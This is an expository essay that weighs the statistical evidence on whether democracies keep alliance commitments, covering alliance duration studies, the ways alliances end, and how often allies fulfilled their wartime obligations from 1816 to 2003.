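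Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, agree that most people don't know what alliance treaties say, but expect nearly the opposite result. They argue that the wording becomes very prominent once a crisis might trigger the treaty, because the leader's opponents can accuse him of abandoning an ally and risking the nation's honour. In both accounts voters start paying attention late, but the accounts differ on whether voters will then be angrier about the war or about the broken promise.

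Chiba and colleagues cite an argument by Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith that a public may do better if its leader breaks an agreement, and better still if it then replaces him, in the hope that other countries will trust the next leader. A leader in that position can lose office for doing what the voters wanted. This gives him good reason to avoid making the promise, but it does little to protect an ally that already relies on one.

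### Can a government bind the next one?

Defenders of democratic reliability accept that governments change, but reply that treaties and institutions bind their successors. *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment* (Mattes 2012) examines when a government will bind its successors with a defence pact instead of a looser consultation pact. Mattes expects it to do so when its likely successors disagree with it about the alliance, when it thinks it will lose power soon, and when the drawbacks of binding them aren't too great. Data on alliances from 1945 to 2003 supported her predictions.

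This fits half of Gartzke and Gleditsch's argument very well. Governments choose a firm treaty because they don't expect an informal understanding to survive the next election. But Mattes thinks the firm treaty is a large part of why democracies make reliable allies, whereas Gartzke and Gleditsch think democracies with such a treaty may still be less reliable than states that didn't need one.

There is some evidence that successors keep the treaties they inherit. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) covers bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. When an autocracy's new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had, the state was more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end. In democracies, a change of supporters made no difference. This is evidence against the view that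 elections make foreign policy unstable. It is weaker evidence against Gartzke and Gleditsch's argument, because a successor at 0.3 who kept the treaty in peacetime and then stayed out of the war would count as reliable in these data.

Leeds and Mattes later widened the test to UN General Assembly voting, economic sanctions and trade in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (2022). Democracies were at least as consistent as autocracies overall, but in trade they also tended to change course when a leader with different supporters took over. Mattes points out in an interview, *Book Talk* (2023), that trade is where it's clearest who gains and loses from a policy. The trade result is relevant to Gartzke and Gleditsch's argument, which is partly about such gains and losses and each new government's incentive to look after its own supporters. A promise to fight also carries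 heavy burdens that fall on some people more than others, so it may resemble trade more than a UN vote.

In the interview, Mattes gives two reasons for the general steadiness. The first is that democratic leaders need broad support, so successive leaders tend to share some supporters. If each needs 55 per cent of the voters, at least 10 per cent must have backed both. Two dictators who each depend on 5 per cent of the population need not share any supporters. In the model, this overlap would narrow the range of possible successors. If elections never produced a government further from the ally than 0.2, every successor would honour the treaty and turnover would do no harm.

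Her other reason is that legislatures, courts and officials can obstruct a leader who wants change. South Africa's courts held that the government couldn't leave the International Criminal Court without a mandate from parliament, and the country is still a member. In the Philippines, President Duterte announced that he would move away from the United States and towards China. Mattes attributes his failure partly to a bureaucracy that had long ago built the American alliance into its routines. Obstacles like these make breaking a commitment harder, which again means a larger r. If r rose from 0.05 to about 0.12, even a successor at 1/3 would fight.

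But binding a successor in this way can mean ignoring the voters. Suppose voters at 0.3 elect a government at 0.3, which would stay out of the war if left alone. An institution strong enough to make that government fight would override the people who had just elected it, and the more reliably institutions can do this, the less elections decide.

This objection works well against the argument about courts and officials. In both of Mattes's examples, an institution kept a country in an arrangement that its leader wanted to leave, but neither example required anyone to go to war against the voters' wishes. The objection works less well against the point about overlapping support, because there the new government keeps the promise willingly. It also assumes that voters' views of the war don't change when they learn that their country made a promise. If the promise does change what voters want,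 a government can keep it and still be responsive to them.

But overlap can shrink as parties polarise. Mattes warns that a new government may then undo its predecessor's work simply because the predecessor did it, and that democratic backsliding could weaken the institutions that slow a leader down.

Another reply is that the next government influences a treaty before anyone signs it. A legislative coalition usually has to approve the treaty, and Chiba and colleagues observe that this coalition includes politicians who hope to govern later. They may have to keep the promise themselves, so they press for a cautious one. In the model, every possible successor would honor a treaty that covered only wars costing 0.08 or less. The United States placed this sort of restriction on SEATO when it limited its obligation to communist aggression.

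Chiba and colleagues looked for the same caution in 536 alliances that states formed between 1815 and 2003. About a third promised only consultation, and 45 per cent of the 260 defence pacts limited the circumstances in which members had to act. Both features were more common when more of the founding members were democracies. When the researchers instead compared alliances that had at least one democratic founder with those that had none, the result for consultation held up, but the result for limited defence pacts was weaker. So the pattern is clearest in alliances made up mostly of democracies.

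This is slightly at odds with Mattes's finding. A government on its way out may want the firmest treaty it can get, while colleagues who expect to stay in politics may want a looser one. If those colleagues usually win, democracies will break few promises, but partly because they have promised less. An ally deciding whether to rely on a democracy has to look at what the treaty leaves out as well as how often democracies keep treaties.

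A leader who reneges might also suffer more from the loss of reputation than he does in the model. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* studies a model of repeated cooperation in which foreign governments refuse to work with a leader who has cheated for as long as he stays in office. Citizens then have a reason to remove him, if doing so isn't too difficult. Removing a leader is usually easier in a democracy, so an elected successor who breaks his predecessor's treaty may be risking his job. But cooperation can resume once voters have replaced him, which limits the damage to the country that broke its word and doesn't help an ally that has already lost its war.

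*Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (Nieman and Gibler 2023) argues that geopolitical circumstances matter more than domestic politics, so both sides of this debate may be giving domestic politics too much weight. The model somewhat supports that view. With the same elections and treaty, all successors help when the burden of fighting is 0.05, and 60 per cent help when it is 0.15. When it is 0.25, none has anything to gain by keeping the promise.

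## Evidence from how long alliances last

The oldest statistical evidence on how often elections undo treaties concerns how long alliances last. Gaubatz used records that J. David Singer and Melvin Small had compiled for the Correlates of War project, which list alliance memberships from 1815 to 1965. He compared alliances between two democracies, between two non-democracies, and between one of each. Those between two democracies lasted longest, but he found no such advantage for democracies' alliances in general.

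This fits his own argument less well than it first appears to. Most of his reasons for trusting democracies, such as stable public opinion and respect for law, concern the state that makes the promise, so they should apply to mixed alliances too. If an autocracy had a 4 per cent chance of leaving an alliance in any year and a democracy a 1 per cent chance, whoever the partner was, the yearly risk of a breakup would be about 8 per cent for two autocracies, 5 per cent for a mixed pair and 2 per cent for two democracies. Mixed alliances should then clearly outlast alliances between autocracies. If they don't, perhaps democracies are reliable only towards each other, or autocracies leave democracies sooner than they leave other autocracies. The length of an alliance doesn't show which partner left, so an autocracy can't use it to work out which explanation is right.

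### Measuring lifetimes

A simple average of alliance lifetimes can mislead, because some alliances are still in force when a study ends. If three alliances ended after 5, 10 and 15 years and a fourth is still in force after 40, leaving out the fourth gives an average of 10 years and ignores the most durable alliance. Counting the fourth as if it ended at 40 years gives an average of 17.5, which is also too low. These errors could badly distort a comparison between democracies and autocracies, because democracies have been most numerous in recent decades and many of their alliances haven't ended yet.

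Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, deals with this by estimating a hazard rate, which here is the chance that an alliance ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The four alliances above lasted a total of 70 years and three of them ended, so their hazard is about 4.3 per cent a year. If the hazard never changed, the average lifetime would be about 23 years. The surviving alliance contributes 40 of the 70 years but no ending. Statisticians call it a censored case because they know only that its lifetime is at least 40 years. A researcher can then ask whether the hazard is lower when the partners are democracies, while allowing for other differences between alliances.

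In *Alliance Duration and Democracy* (1997), William Reed repeated and extended Gaubatz's test with better methods and again found that alliances between democracies lasted longer.

In *Testing Alternative Models of Alliance Duration*, D. Scott Bennett (1997) compared democracy with other explanations for why alliances last. Allies may need each other's strength against a threat. A strong state may be protecting a weak one in return for some of its freedom of action. Domestic politics may favour the alliance, or the alliance may have built up institutions that make it harder to leave. Bennett objected that researchers had tested these ideas separately, so he tested them together on 207 alliances from 1816 to 1984. He found an effect of democracy with one measure of it but not with another. As *Premature Alliance Termination* points out, he also found no statistically significant link between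 a change of regime and the end of an alliance.

Alliances between two democracies are rare in the historical data, so a finding that depends on the measure of democracy may rest on only a few cases. They made up 7 per cent, or about 21, of the 304 alliances in a sample that Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun later assembled. Reclassifying a few borderline countries can alter a comparison based on so few treaties.

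### How alliances end

In *Premature Alliance Termination*, a 2006 paper published the following year as *Terminating Alliances*, Leeds and Savun objected to using how long an alliance lasts as a measure of reliability. They followed bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 to the end of 2001 and recorded how each one ended.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Average length in years |
|---|---|---|
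| Expired on schedule | 47 | 7.9 |
| An outside power ended a member's independence | 33 | 11.2 |
| Breach | 105 | 8.8 |
| Renegotiation of the main obligations | 75 | 14.3 |
| Censored | 44 | |

The censored cases are 27 alliances that were still in force and 17 that the partners replaced with new ones containing the same main obligations. The British alliance with Poland is in the second row, because Germany conquered Poland in 1939.

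Alliances that ended in breach lasted slightly longer on average than those that ran their full term. Because Gaubatz measures how long alliances last, a five-year pact that both sides fully honor scores lower than a twenty-year pact that one side breaks after ten years.

Leeds and Savun therefore estimated separate hazards for breach and renegotiation. When they studied breach, they treated an alliance that ended in some other way as censored from then on, as if the study had stopped then. This works only if the kinds of ending are independent of each other after accounting for the features the model measures. But allies may tend to renegotiate just as one of them is about to walk out, in which case the estimates would understate the risk of breach. Democracies in particular could look more reliable than they were if they avoided formal breaches by pressing their partners to accept weaker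 terms. Leeds and Savun found no sign that alliances with democratic members ended in renegotiation more often, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

They did find a difference in breach, reporting that the risk was 55 per cent lower when the members were democracies. They scored each alliance 0, 1 or 2 for the number of its members that were democracies, using a threshold of 6 on Polity's democracy scale. The 55 per cent figure is for one step on their scale, such as from no democracies to one. The estimated coefficient is -0.787, so each step multiplies the hazard of breach by e to the power of -0.787, or 0.455. Two steps multiply it by 0.21, a reduction of 79 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for one step is wide, running from a reduction of 23 per cent to one of 73 per cent.

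If two autocracies had a 4 per cent yearly risk of breach and nothing else could end their alliance, they would have a 56 per cent chance of a breach over twenty years. A difference of this size would lower that chance to 31 per cent for a mixed pair and 15 per cent for two democracies.

This is better evidence for democratic reliability than length alone, but it doesn't show that democracies treat autocratic partners well. The scoring assumes that adding the first democracy to an alliance lowers the hazard by the same proportion as adding the second. If the whole benefit came from alliances between two democracies, the model's estimates would still show some benefit for mixed alliances.

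Leeds and Savun also did not record which member was responsible for a breach, because former allies usually blame each other. If the hazard for an alliance of two autocracies is set at 100, with each contributing 50, the estimated hazard for a mixed alliance is about 45. Even if the democracy never broke a treaty, its autocratic partner would have to contribute slightly less than the 50 it would contribute alongside another autocracy. So at the central estimate, the good faith of democracies can't fully explain the lower hazard. Democracies may choose their autocratic partners carefully, or those partners may have more to lose by leaving. At the weak end of the confidence interval, though, the hazard for a mixed alliance is about 77, which could be explained entirely by democracies breaking their promises about half as often as autocracies.

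Under the coding rule, a member counts as a democracy only if it was one when it signed and still is one in the year of observation. If a coup overthrew a democracy and the new regime broke its treaties, the breach would count against non-democracies, even though the ally had relied on a democracy's promise. Leeds and Savun say that almost all the states that entered alliances as democracies remained democracies while the alliance lasted, so this probably affected few cases in their data. The risk of such a breach would matter more to a partner of a democracy whose institutions looked fragile.

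The model also did not account for how much each treaty required. A treaty that only requires consultation is hard to breach, and Chiba and colleagues found that democracies rely more on such treaties. Some of the lower hazard may therefore reflect easier promises. The sample excludes treaties with more than two members, so it omits NATO, the most prominent alliance of democracies.

### What else predicts a breach

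Several other features of an alliance mattered about as much as democracy. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, the risk of breach was 59 per cent lower when a major power had allied with a minor one, and 62 per cent lower when the treaty also covered something non-military, such as trade or a territorial settlement. Leeds and Savun think the second result arises because a state that breaks such a treaty also loses the non-military benefits. They admit that they can't separate the effect of the clause from the circumstances that led states to include it. States on good terms may be more likely both to add a trade clause and to keep their word.

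The risk of breach roughly doubled with each step up a three-level scale of how much military coordination a treaty required in peacetime. Leeds and Savun had predicted the opposite. They have no clear explanation, but suggest that demanding treaties may collapse early in disputes over how to carry them out. They give the example of a 1980 alliance between Syria and Libya that was supposed to merge their armed forces and quickly failed.

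Ratified treaties were no less likely to end in breach than agreements made by leaders alone. This counts against the argument that a democratic government binds its successors by writing a treaty into domestic law. But the test pooled all states, including autocracies where ratification may have been a formality, so it could have missed an effect that exists only where a legislature can resist the executive.

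An alliance was also more likely to end early when the circumstances behind it changed. If either member's share of world power had moved by more than 10 per cent in either direction since the signing, the hazard of breach or renegotiation was 88 per cent higher. A weaker state has less to offer its ally, while a stronger one may no longer need help and may prefer to act independently. The hazard was 53 per cent higher if a member's political institutions had changed by at least two points on either Polity's democracy scale or its autocracy scale. Bennett had found no significant effect of regime change, but he had looked only for changes within the same five-year period as the end of the alliance. Leeds and Savun compared each year with the year of signing, so their method could also detect a change that took ten years to undermine an alliance.

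These results cover the whole sample, so they don't show whether democracies keep to a treaty better than autocracies do once the balance of power has shifted. Testing that would require estimating the effect of power changes separately for each group.

### When a leader with different supporters takes over

In the turnover model, a treaty is in danger when a new government has different aims from the government that signed it. A change of leader is a poor sign of this. When John Major replaced Margaret Thatcher as Britain's prime minister in 1990, the same party stayed in office and relied on much the same voters, whereas Tony Blair's victory in 1997 brought in a party with a different base. A study that counted both as turnover would mix elections that might threaten a treaty with handovers that probably wouldn't.

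Leeds, Mattes and Jeremy Vogel collected new data for *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* to separate these cases. *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura 2016) later presented a dataset that identifies leaders whose main support comes from different social groups than their predecessor's did.

The 2009 study is the most direct test of whether a change of leader leads democracies to break their promises. In it, autocracies were more likely to abandon an alliance early after a leader with different supporters took power, but democracies were not.

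The result is less of a problem for the view that democracies are worse allies overall, because it compares each type of state with itself, in years with and without a change of supporters. Autocracies may go decades without such a change. Suppose an autocracy has one in twenty-five years, with a 20 per cent risk of breaking its alliance that year and a 1.5 per cent risk in every other year. Its chance of a breach over the period would be 44 per cent. If a democracy's risk were 2.5 per cent every year, with or without a change of supporters, its chance of a breach over the same period would be slightly higher, at 47 per cent.

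Leeds and Savun's estimate makes it unlikely that democracies break more written treaties than autocracies do. But an ally may also care when a breach is likely. In this example, the autocracy's partner has one very dangerous year and may see it coming, perhaps because the ruler is old or a rebellion is gaining ground. The democracy's partner faces a steady risk and can't use the election calendar to predict when a breach is more likely.

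The sample also contains only written alliances. If Gartzke and Gleditsch are right that treaties partly make up for a democracy's weak informal assurances, treaties should hold up reasonably well when governments change. The damage from elections would appear in informal alignments, such as the American expectation in 1962 of helping India, which have no recorded end date. A finding that democratic successors keep inherited treaties therefore supports relying on a democracy's treaties, but it doesn't support relying on what its current leaders say they would do.

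The later book by Leeds and Mattes also included alliances. According to Rice University's *New Rice book*, it covered leadership changes around the world from 1918 to 2018. That period includes the first decades after the Cold War, when there were many more democracies than Gaubatz could study.

### When democracies are common

Democracies may stick together less as they become more common. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012), in *Fading Friendships*, argue that states act on a shared identity most when few others share it. In a world of fifty states with five democracies, each democracy has four obvious partners, and the other forty-five states might threaten all five for similar reasons. If forty of the fifty are democracies, a government can infer little about whose side another state is on from the fact that it is a democracy, and will pay more attention to territory, trade or particular rivals.

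They explored the idea with a computer simulation in which states propose alliances to one another, and with historical data on who allied with whom. In both, democracies seemed to ally eagerly with each other where they were scarce, and this tie seemed to weaken relative to other common interests as democracy spread. The simulation simplifies states into either democracies or autocracies, and they don't look far ahead when they accept a partner.

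The study is about how governments choose allies, and a government with less reason to sign a treaty may still keep the ones it has signed. But Leeds and Savun assume that leaders begin to consider leaving an alliance when its benefits no longer justify its obligations. If two governments valued their alliance partly because both were democracies, the spread of democracy would reduce that value and make the treaty more vulnerable to other disputes. Evidence from the nineteenth century and the early Cold War would then overstate how durable we should expect alliances between democracies to be now.

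This is a reason to be cautious about the older results, but not evidence that they have reversed. Gartzke and Weisiger make the related point that when researchers add recent years to an old dataset and get a different answer, the new data may be better or the world may have changed.

### Treaties that nobody tests

The United States and Japan signed their present security treaty in 1960. Japan has not suffered an armed attack by another state since then, so the treaty has never required the United States to go to war for it. A study of how long alliances last would count this as more than sixty years of success. That may well be right, if the treaty has deterred an attack. But the data would look the same if no enemy had ever considered attacking, as may be true of many alliances in peaceful regions. The treaty's age can't show what an American president would do if defending Japan meant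 heavy losses.

A peaceful alliance is still some evidence of reliability. The United States has kept tens of thousands of troops in Japan for decades, which it would be unlikely to do if it had lost interest in defending the country. But many treaties demand much less. Two thirds of the alliances in Leeds and Savun's sample had no explicit provision for military coordination in peacetime, so their members could leave them in force with very little effort. A leader who had privately decided never to fight for an ally would have had no reason to reveal this by cancelling such a treaty.

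Even when war does come, an ally's failure to help may not show up in the data. Kenya and Ethiopia had a mutual defence pact when Somalia and Ethiopia went to war in 1977, but Kenya took no active part. The two governments reaffirmed their pact after the war, and *Premature Alliance Termination* records it as continuing, because it generally follows the members' own view of whether an alliance is still in force. Under that rule, whether a broken promise counts as ending an alliance depends partly on how the injured ally responds. A weak state that needs its protector has good reason to stay quiet, which may explain some of the low recorded rate of breach between major and minor powers.

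Looking only at invoked alliances avoids these problems. Harrison's 2013 master's thesis, *Are Democracies More or Less Likely to Abrogate Alliances?*, did this for 1816 to 1991 and found little evidence that democracy made a difference.

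## Evidence from what allies did when war came

Two studies from 1980 found that states seldom joined their allies' wars. Alan Sabrosky found that allies honoured their alliances in 27 per cent of cases, while Randolph Siverson and Joel King put the figure at 23 per cent, according to Storm. Both studies covered the period from about 1815 to 1965. On those figures, a government that planned its defence around an ally would usually not have received that ally's help.

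Leaving out wars that a treaty didn't cover, as Leeds, Long and Mitchell proposed, can greatly change how reliable allies appear. Suppose states with allies go to war on 100 occasions, and the ally joins in on 27 of them. In 40 of the other cases the treaty required nothing, because it named a different enemy or region, or promised only consultation, so those cases are left out. In another 18 the ally had promised to stay neutral, and did. Allies therefore kept 45 of the remaining 60 promises, and the rate rises from 27 to 75 per cent without any change in what the states did.

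The three researchers read the real treaties and found that allies had honoured 74.5 per cent of the commitments triggered by wars between 1816 and 1944. This average combines promises to stay out of a war with promises to join one, which are usually much harder to keep. In the invented example, allies kept all 18 promises of neutrality but only 27 of the 42 promises to fight, so the relevant rate for a state with a defence pact is 64 per cent.

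### Which promises failed before 1945

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds tried to explain why states broke a quarter of their alliance commitments when war came. She started from formal theorists' argument that making an alliance requires sacrifices, so leaders will mostly sign the ones they expect to honour. If so, violations need a special explanation, and she considered two kinds. The state may lose less than others would by breaking its word, or something important may have changed since it signed.

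Leeds's data on commitments between 1816 and 1944 supported both explanations. States were more likely to violate a treaty if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed it, changes which she calls "powerful predictors". Autocracies also broke their promises more often than democracies, and major powers more often than minor ones. Leeds argues that autocracies and major powers suffer less when they renege.

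Russia's exit from the First World War shows how a change in who makes policy can undo a promise. In September 1914 the tsar's government agreed with Britain and France that none of them would make a separate peace. The Bolsheviks, who took power in November 1917, had opposed the war from the start and did not consider themselves bound by the tsar's agreements. Four months later they signed a separate peace with Germany at Brest-Litovsk.

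Leeds and Savun later found that shifts in power and in political institutions also made alliances more likely to end early. The peacetime and wartime studies count different events, so their agreement is good evidence that such changes make promises less reliable.

Leeds found that both regime type and institutional change mattered. The estimate for regime type holds institutional change constant, so if democracies' institutions were also steadier, their total advantage before 1945 was larger than that estimate. Suppose, for example, that any state breaks 15 per cent of its promises if its institutions have stayed the same and 50 per cent if they have changed. Suppose also that institutions have changed in 40 per cent of the cases involving autocracies but in only 10 per cent of those involving democracies. Autocracies would then break 29 per cent of their promises and democracies 18.5 per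 cent. A regression that held institutional change constant would find no effect of democracy, yet an ally would still be safer with the democracy.

However, there were few democracies for most of this period, so wars seldom tested their promises. If democracies had broken two of 20 promises, their violation rate would be 10 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 32 per cent. That range includes the 25 per cent rate for allies in general. With so few cases, the behaviour of two or three governments in one large war could decide whether democracies looked better than autocracies.

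The result for major powers also limits what a democracy's ally could expect. Britain in the 1930s was both a democracy and a major power, so its allies had one reason to expect better treatment than usual and one reason to expect worse.

### The comparison reverses

*You Can Count on Me?*, an unpublished 2003 conference paper by Leeds and Jennifer Gigliotti-Labay, extended the data to 1991. In the extended data, democracies had the worse record, fulfilling 34 per cent of their commitments while other states fulfilled 57 per cent.

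According to Gartzke and Gleditsch, as cited by Storm, allies kept 52 per cent of their promises overall. For the three figures to be consistent, democracies must have accounted for a little over a fifth of the cases. The overall rate also implies a steep fall after 1945. If allies kept about 75 per cent of their promises before then, they must have kept only about 29 per cent afterwards if half of all the cases came in the later period, or about 6 per cent if a third did.

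Gartzke and Gleditsch published their own comparison in 2004, using two sets of data. For the first, they used COW's records of wars and alliances to match each warring state to its allies, then checked whether each ally intervened. This produced 480 pairs from 64 cases. Democratic allies intervened in 6 per cent of their pairs and other allies in 16.3 per cent.

Both rates are very low. Since COW doesn't record treaties' conditions, this test, like the 1980 studies, includes allies that had promised nothing for the war in question. If the treaties of democracies and autocracies were equally demanding, this would lower both rates but leave the comparison fair. But Chiba and colleagues found that alliances with more democratic founders were more likely to promise only consultation. A democracy that consulted its ally and then stayed out of the war, as such a treaty allows, would count against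 democracies in this test.

Large alliances also strongly influence the result, because each member that stays out adds another pair. Suppose democracies had intervened in 6 of 60 pairs, or 10 per cent. If 20 democratic members of one large pact then stayed out of each of two more wars, the rate would fall to 6 of 100, or 6 per cent. That two-fifths drop would come from only two crises, in each of which the members may have made a single collective decision.

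The estimated effect of democracy on intervention was -0.509, with a p-value of 0.035. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance if democracy made no difference. Gartzke and Gleditsch used a one-tailed test, which counts only chance results in the direction they had predicted. A two-tailed test is more suitable because a result in the other direction would also have been of interest, as support for Gaubatz, Lipson and Leeds. It doubles the p-value to 0.07, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from about -1.06 to 0.04, just includes zero.

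Even that may overstate how much evidence the 480 pairs provide. Each case supplied 7.5 pairs on average, and allies in the same war do not decide independently. They face the same enemy, consult each other, and may all wait for the strongest member to act. If the correlation between decisions in the same war is only 0.1 and the pairs are spread evenly across the cases, the 480 pairs contain as much information as about 290 independent ones. If the original calculation treated every pair as independent, allowing for this would raise the two-tailed p-value from 0.07 to about 0.16. The result still favours the view that democracies intervene less, but a difference this size could easily arise by chance.

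The second test uses ATOP, so it accounts for each treaty's conditions. Across 273 cases, the odds that a democracy violated its commitment were 2.5 times the odds for other states.

An odds ratio of 2.5 means that democracies had 2.5 times the odds of breaking a commitment, not 2.5 times the probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Other states in the paper by Leeds and Gigliotti-Labay violated 43 per cent of their commitments, so their odds of violation were 0.43 divided by 0.57, or 0.754. Multiplying by 2.5 gives odds of 1.886 for democracies. To turn odds back into a probability, we divide them by one plus themselves. Here that is 1.886 divided by 2.886, so democracies would violate about 65 per cent of their commitments. Multiplying 43 per cent by 2.5 would give 108 per cent, which is impossible.

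The proportional increase in broken promises that an odds ratio implies depends on the starting rate. With a ratio of 2.5, democracies would break about 22 per cent of their promises if other states broke 10 per cent, and about 91 per cent if other states broke 80 per cent.

A violation rate of 65 per cent is almost the same as the 66 per cent implied by the fulfilment rate of 34 per cent that Leeds and Gigliotti-Labay reported for democracies. Their raw percentages imply an odds ratio of 2.6. The two comparisons probably cover many of the same wars and treaties, so we shouldn't treat the second as independent confirmation of the first.

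Leeds and Gigliotti-Labay's own statistical estimate was 0.516, which was not statistically significant. If this is a difference in log odds, it corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7, compared with 2.5 in the raw figures. That would raise a violation rate of 43 per cent to 56 per cent, rather than 65. Part of the raw gap may therefore reflect other differences between the states or their promises. For example, several of the democracies were major powers, which Leeds had found to be less reliable before 1945.

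The statistically insignificant estimate could mean that democracies were as reliable as other states, or that they were considerably less reliable. Either way, it makes it hard to argue that the democratic advantage Leeds found before 1945 lasted throughout the longer period. This is consistent with Nieman and Gibler's view that circumstances, including a state's opportunities to renege, matter more than domestic politics.

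### Half of all promises, and far fewer after 1945

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) found that allies honoured 50 per cent of all commitments between 1816 and 2003. Leeds and her colleagues had reported a rate of roughly 75 per cent for the period before 1945. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the rate differed sharply between the earlier and later periods. Their 50 per cent figure covers democracies and autocracies together.

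The record was worse for defence pacts alone. Using Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, Storm gives a fulfilment rate of 41.18 per cent for the whole period and 13.95 per cent from 1945. She counts 59 cases before 1945 and 43 afterwards, so by these percentages allies honoured their commitments in 36 of the earlier cases and 6 of the later ones.

The later figure is slightly too high. Storm lists 44 cases from 1945 onwards and marks six as honoured. One of the six, the February 1945 agreement on the Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan, was an offence pact with no promise of defence. Without it, allies honoured 5 of 43 defence pacts, or about 12 per cent. The earlier figure would then be 36 or 37 of 59, depending on whether the overall total includes the same mistake.

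Separating the later cases by the size of the alliance reveals a pattern that the overall rate hides:

| Defence pacts that a war invoked | Cases | Honoured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816 to 1944 | 59 | 36 or 37 | 61 to 63% |
| 1945 to 2003, two members | 22 | 5 | 23% |
| 1945 to 2003, three or more members | 21 | 0 | 0% |

Part of the reason may be how the researchers scored larger alliances. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann recorded ANZUS, the pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States, as violated in the Korean War. Storm objects that it should be recorded as honoured, because an updated version of the war data shows that New Zealand did take part. This suggests that one absent member was enough for the whole alliance to count as violated.

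Such a rule is very hard for a big alliance to meet. If each ally has an 80 per cent chance of helping and decides independently, an alliance in which one ally owes help has an 80 per cent chance of meeting it. If 20 allies owe help, the chance that all of them provide it is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 per cent. The alliance would almost certainly count as a failure, even though 16 allies would help on average.

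The Gulf War of 1991 is a real example. Iraq had invaded Kuwait, a fellow member of the Arab League. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Syria, also members, sent troops to the coalition that drove Iraq out, while other members stayed away or sympathised with Iraq. The list records this as a single violation by the Arab League. That is a reasonable judgement on the League as an institution, but a poor guide to whether Kuwait could have relied on Saudi Arabia.

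### Who broke the promises

The same alliances and conflicts also recur in the list. The Arab League alone accounts for seven of the 21 failures by larger alliances. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 counts as three violations because it invoked the Warsaw Pact and Hungary's separate treaties with the Soviet Union and Romania. So the 43 cases amount to far fewer than 43 independent pieces of evidence about whether states keep their word.

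Three more violations come from a 1961 battle between France and Tunisia over the French naval base at Bizerte. France had defence agreements with several former African colonies, including Chad, Gabon and Madagascar, which had been independent for only about a year. None of them fought for France. They may have broken their treaties, but France won within days and did not need their small armies. A state deciding whether to trust an ally cares much more about cases where help could have changed the result.

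Most of the violations provide little evidence about democracies. At least 20 of the 43 cases come from pacts among Arab governments or within the Soviet bloc, where there were hardly any democracies. Allies honoured only two of those 20 commitments. The low rate after 1945 therefore reflects broken commitments by many autocracies as well as by democracies.

In two entries, established democracies fought for an ally. Britain sent troops to defend Malaysia during its 1963–1966 conflict with Indonesia, which appears in the data as a promise kept. Australia and New Zealand fought alongside the United States in Korea. This is the case that Storm thinks Berkemeier and Fuhrmann scored wrongly.

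The American record looks much worse. Ten entries in the list involve an alliance that included the United States. Storm removes five because the United States was the state that needed help, had made no defence promise in the agreement, or had excluded that kind of attack from its obligations. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann score the other five as violations, so by this measure the United States kept none of the defence promises invoked between 1945 and 2003.

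None of the five is a clear case of the United States failing to help an ally that was attacked and had an undisputed claim to its help. Two are the entries for the Football War, in which both sides were American allies. Another is the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, where the American obligation depends on how one reads the 1959 agreement. The other two are crises in the Taiwan Strait.

The first of these began in 1954, before the United States and Taiwan signed their defence treaty that December. The treaty did not enter into force until 3 March 1955. Because the two governments negotiated it during the crisis, it is some evidence of their commitment, but the crisis did not test a promise they had already made in peacetime.

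The second began on 23 August 1958, when China started shelling Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups that Taiwan held near the Chinese coast. The treaty, like SEATO's, required each side to act if the other suffered an armed attack but did not specify how. Congress had separately authorised the president to defend the offshore islands if he thought this necessary to protect Taiwan itself. Taiwan had stationed a third of its forces on them by then, so losing them might have brought down its government.

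The United States responded on a large scale, though it stayed out of the fighting. It supplied air-to-air missiles that helped Taiwan's pilots win their battles, enlarged its fleet in the area to include five aircraft carriers and more than 40 destroyers and destroyer escorts, and prepared plans for nuclear strikes. American warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys through international waters, under orders not to fire unless provoked. On 24 August the destroyer Hopewell went to help a Taiwanese landing ship that Chinese torpedo boats were attacking, and the boats withdrew without firing on the destroyer. China declared a ceasefire on 6 October, and Taiwan kept the islands.

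Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count this as a violation because the United States did not enter the war. Storm argues that it may count as fulfilment, since American support achieved the alliance's purpose. Her reading is better if the question is whether Taiwan got useful help from its ally. The treaty committed the United States to act, and it did. We can't tell from the crisis whether American forces would have fought if China had kept up the blockade or landed on the islands. Storm thinks the record of American deliberations shows that they would have, but plans for a war don't guarantee that a president will order one.

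If we count 1958 as a promise kept, the American record improves from none of five to one of five. If we also drop the Football War, the first Taiwan crisis and the disputed agreement with Pakistan, a single case remains. Neither version is enough to establish whether the United States is a reliable ally in war. The count leaves out South Korea, which American troops defended in 1950 although the two countries had no defence treaty until 1953. That intervention shows the United States was willing to fight for a partner, but not that it would do so because of a promise.

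The data contain so few American cases because war tested only a small share of alliances after 1945. Storm finds that 104 defence pacts were active at some point between 1816 and 1944, and that 53 per cent of them were invoked in war. By another count, 178 were active between 1945 and 2003, and only 19 per cent of those were invoked. All the later cases therefore come from about 34 alliances, and NATO is not one of them.

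### A newer count

*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* uses updated data and reaches a more favourable overall estimate. Over two hundred years, allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked by war and violated about one third. The paper reports separate estimates for alliances and individual allies, which matters in cases like Kuwait's, where some members of an alliance helped and others didn't.

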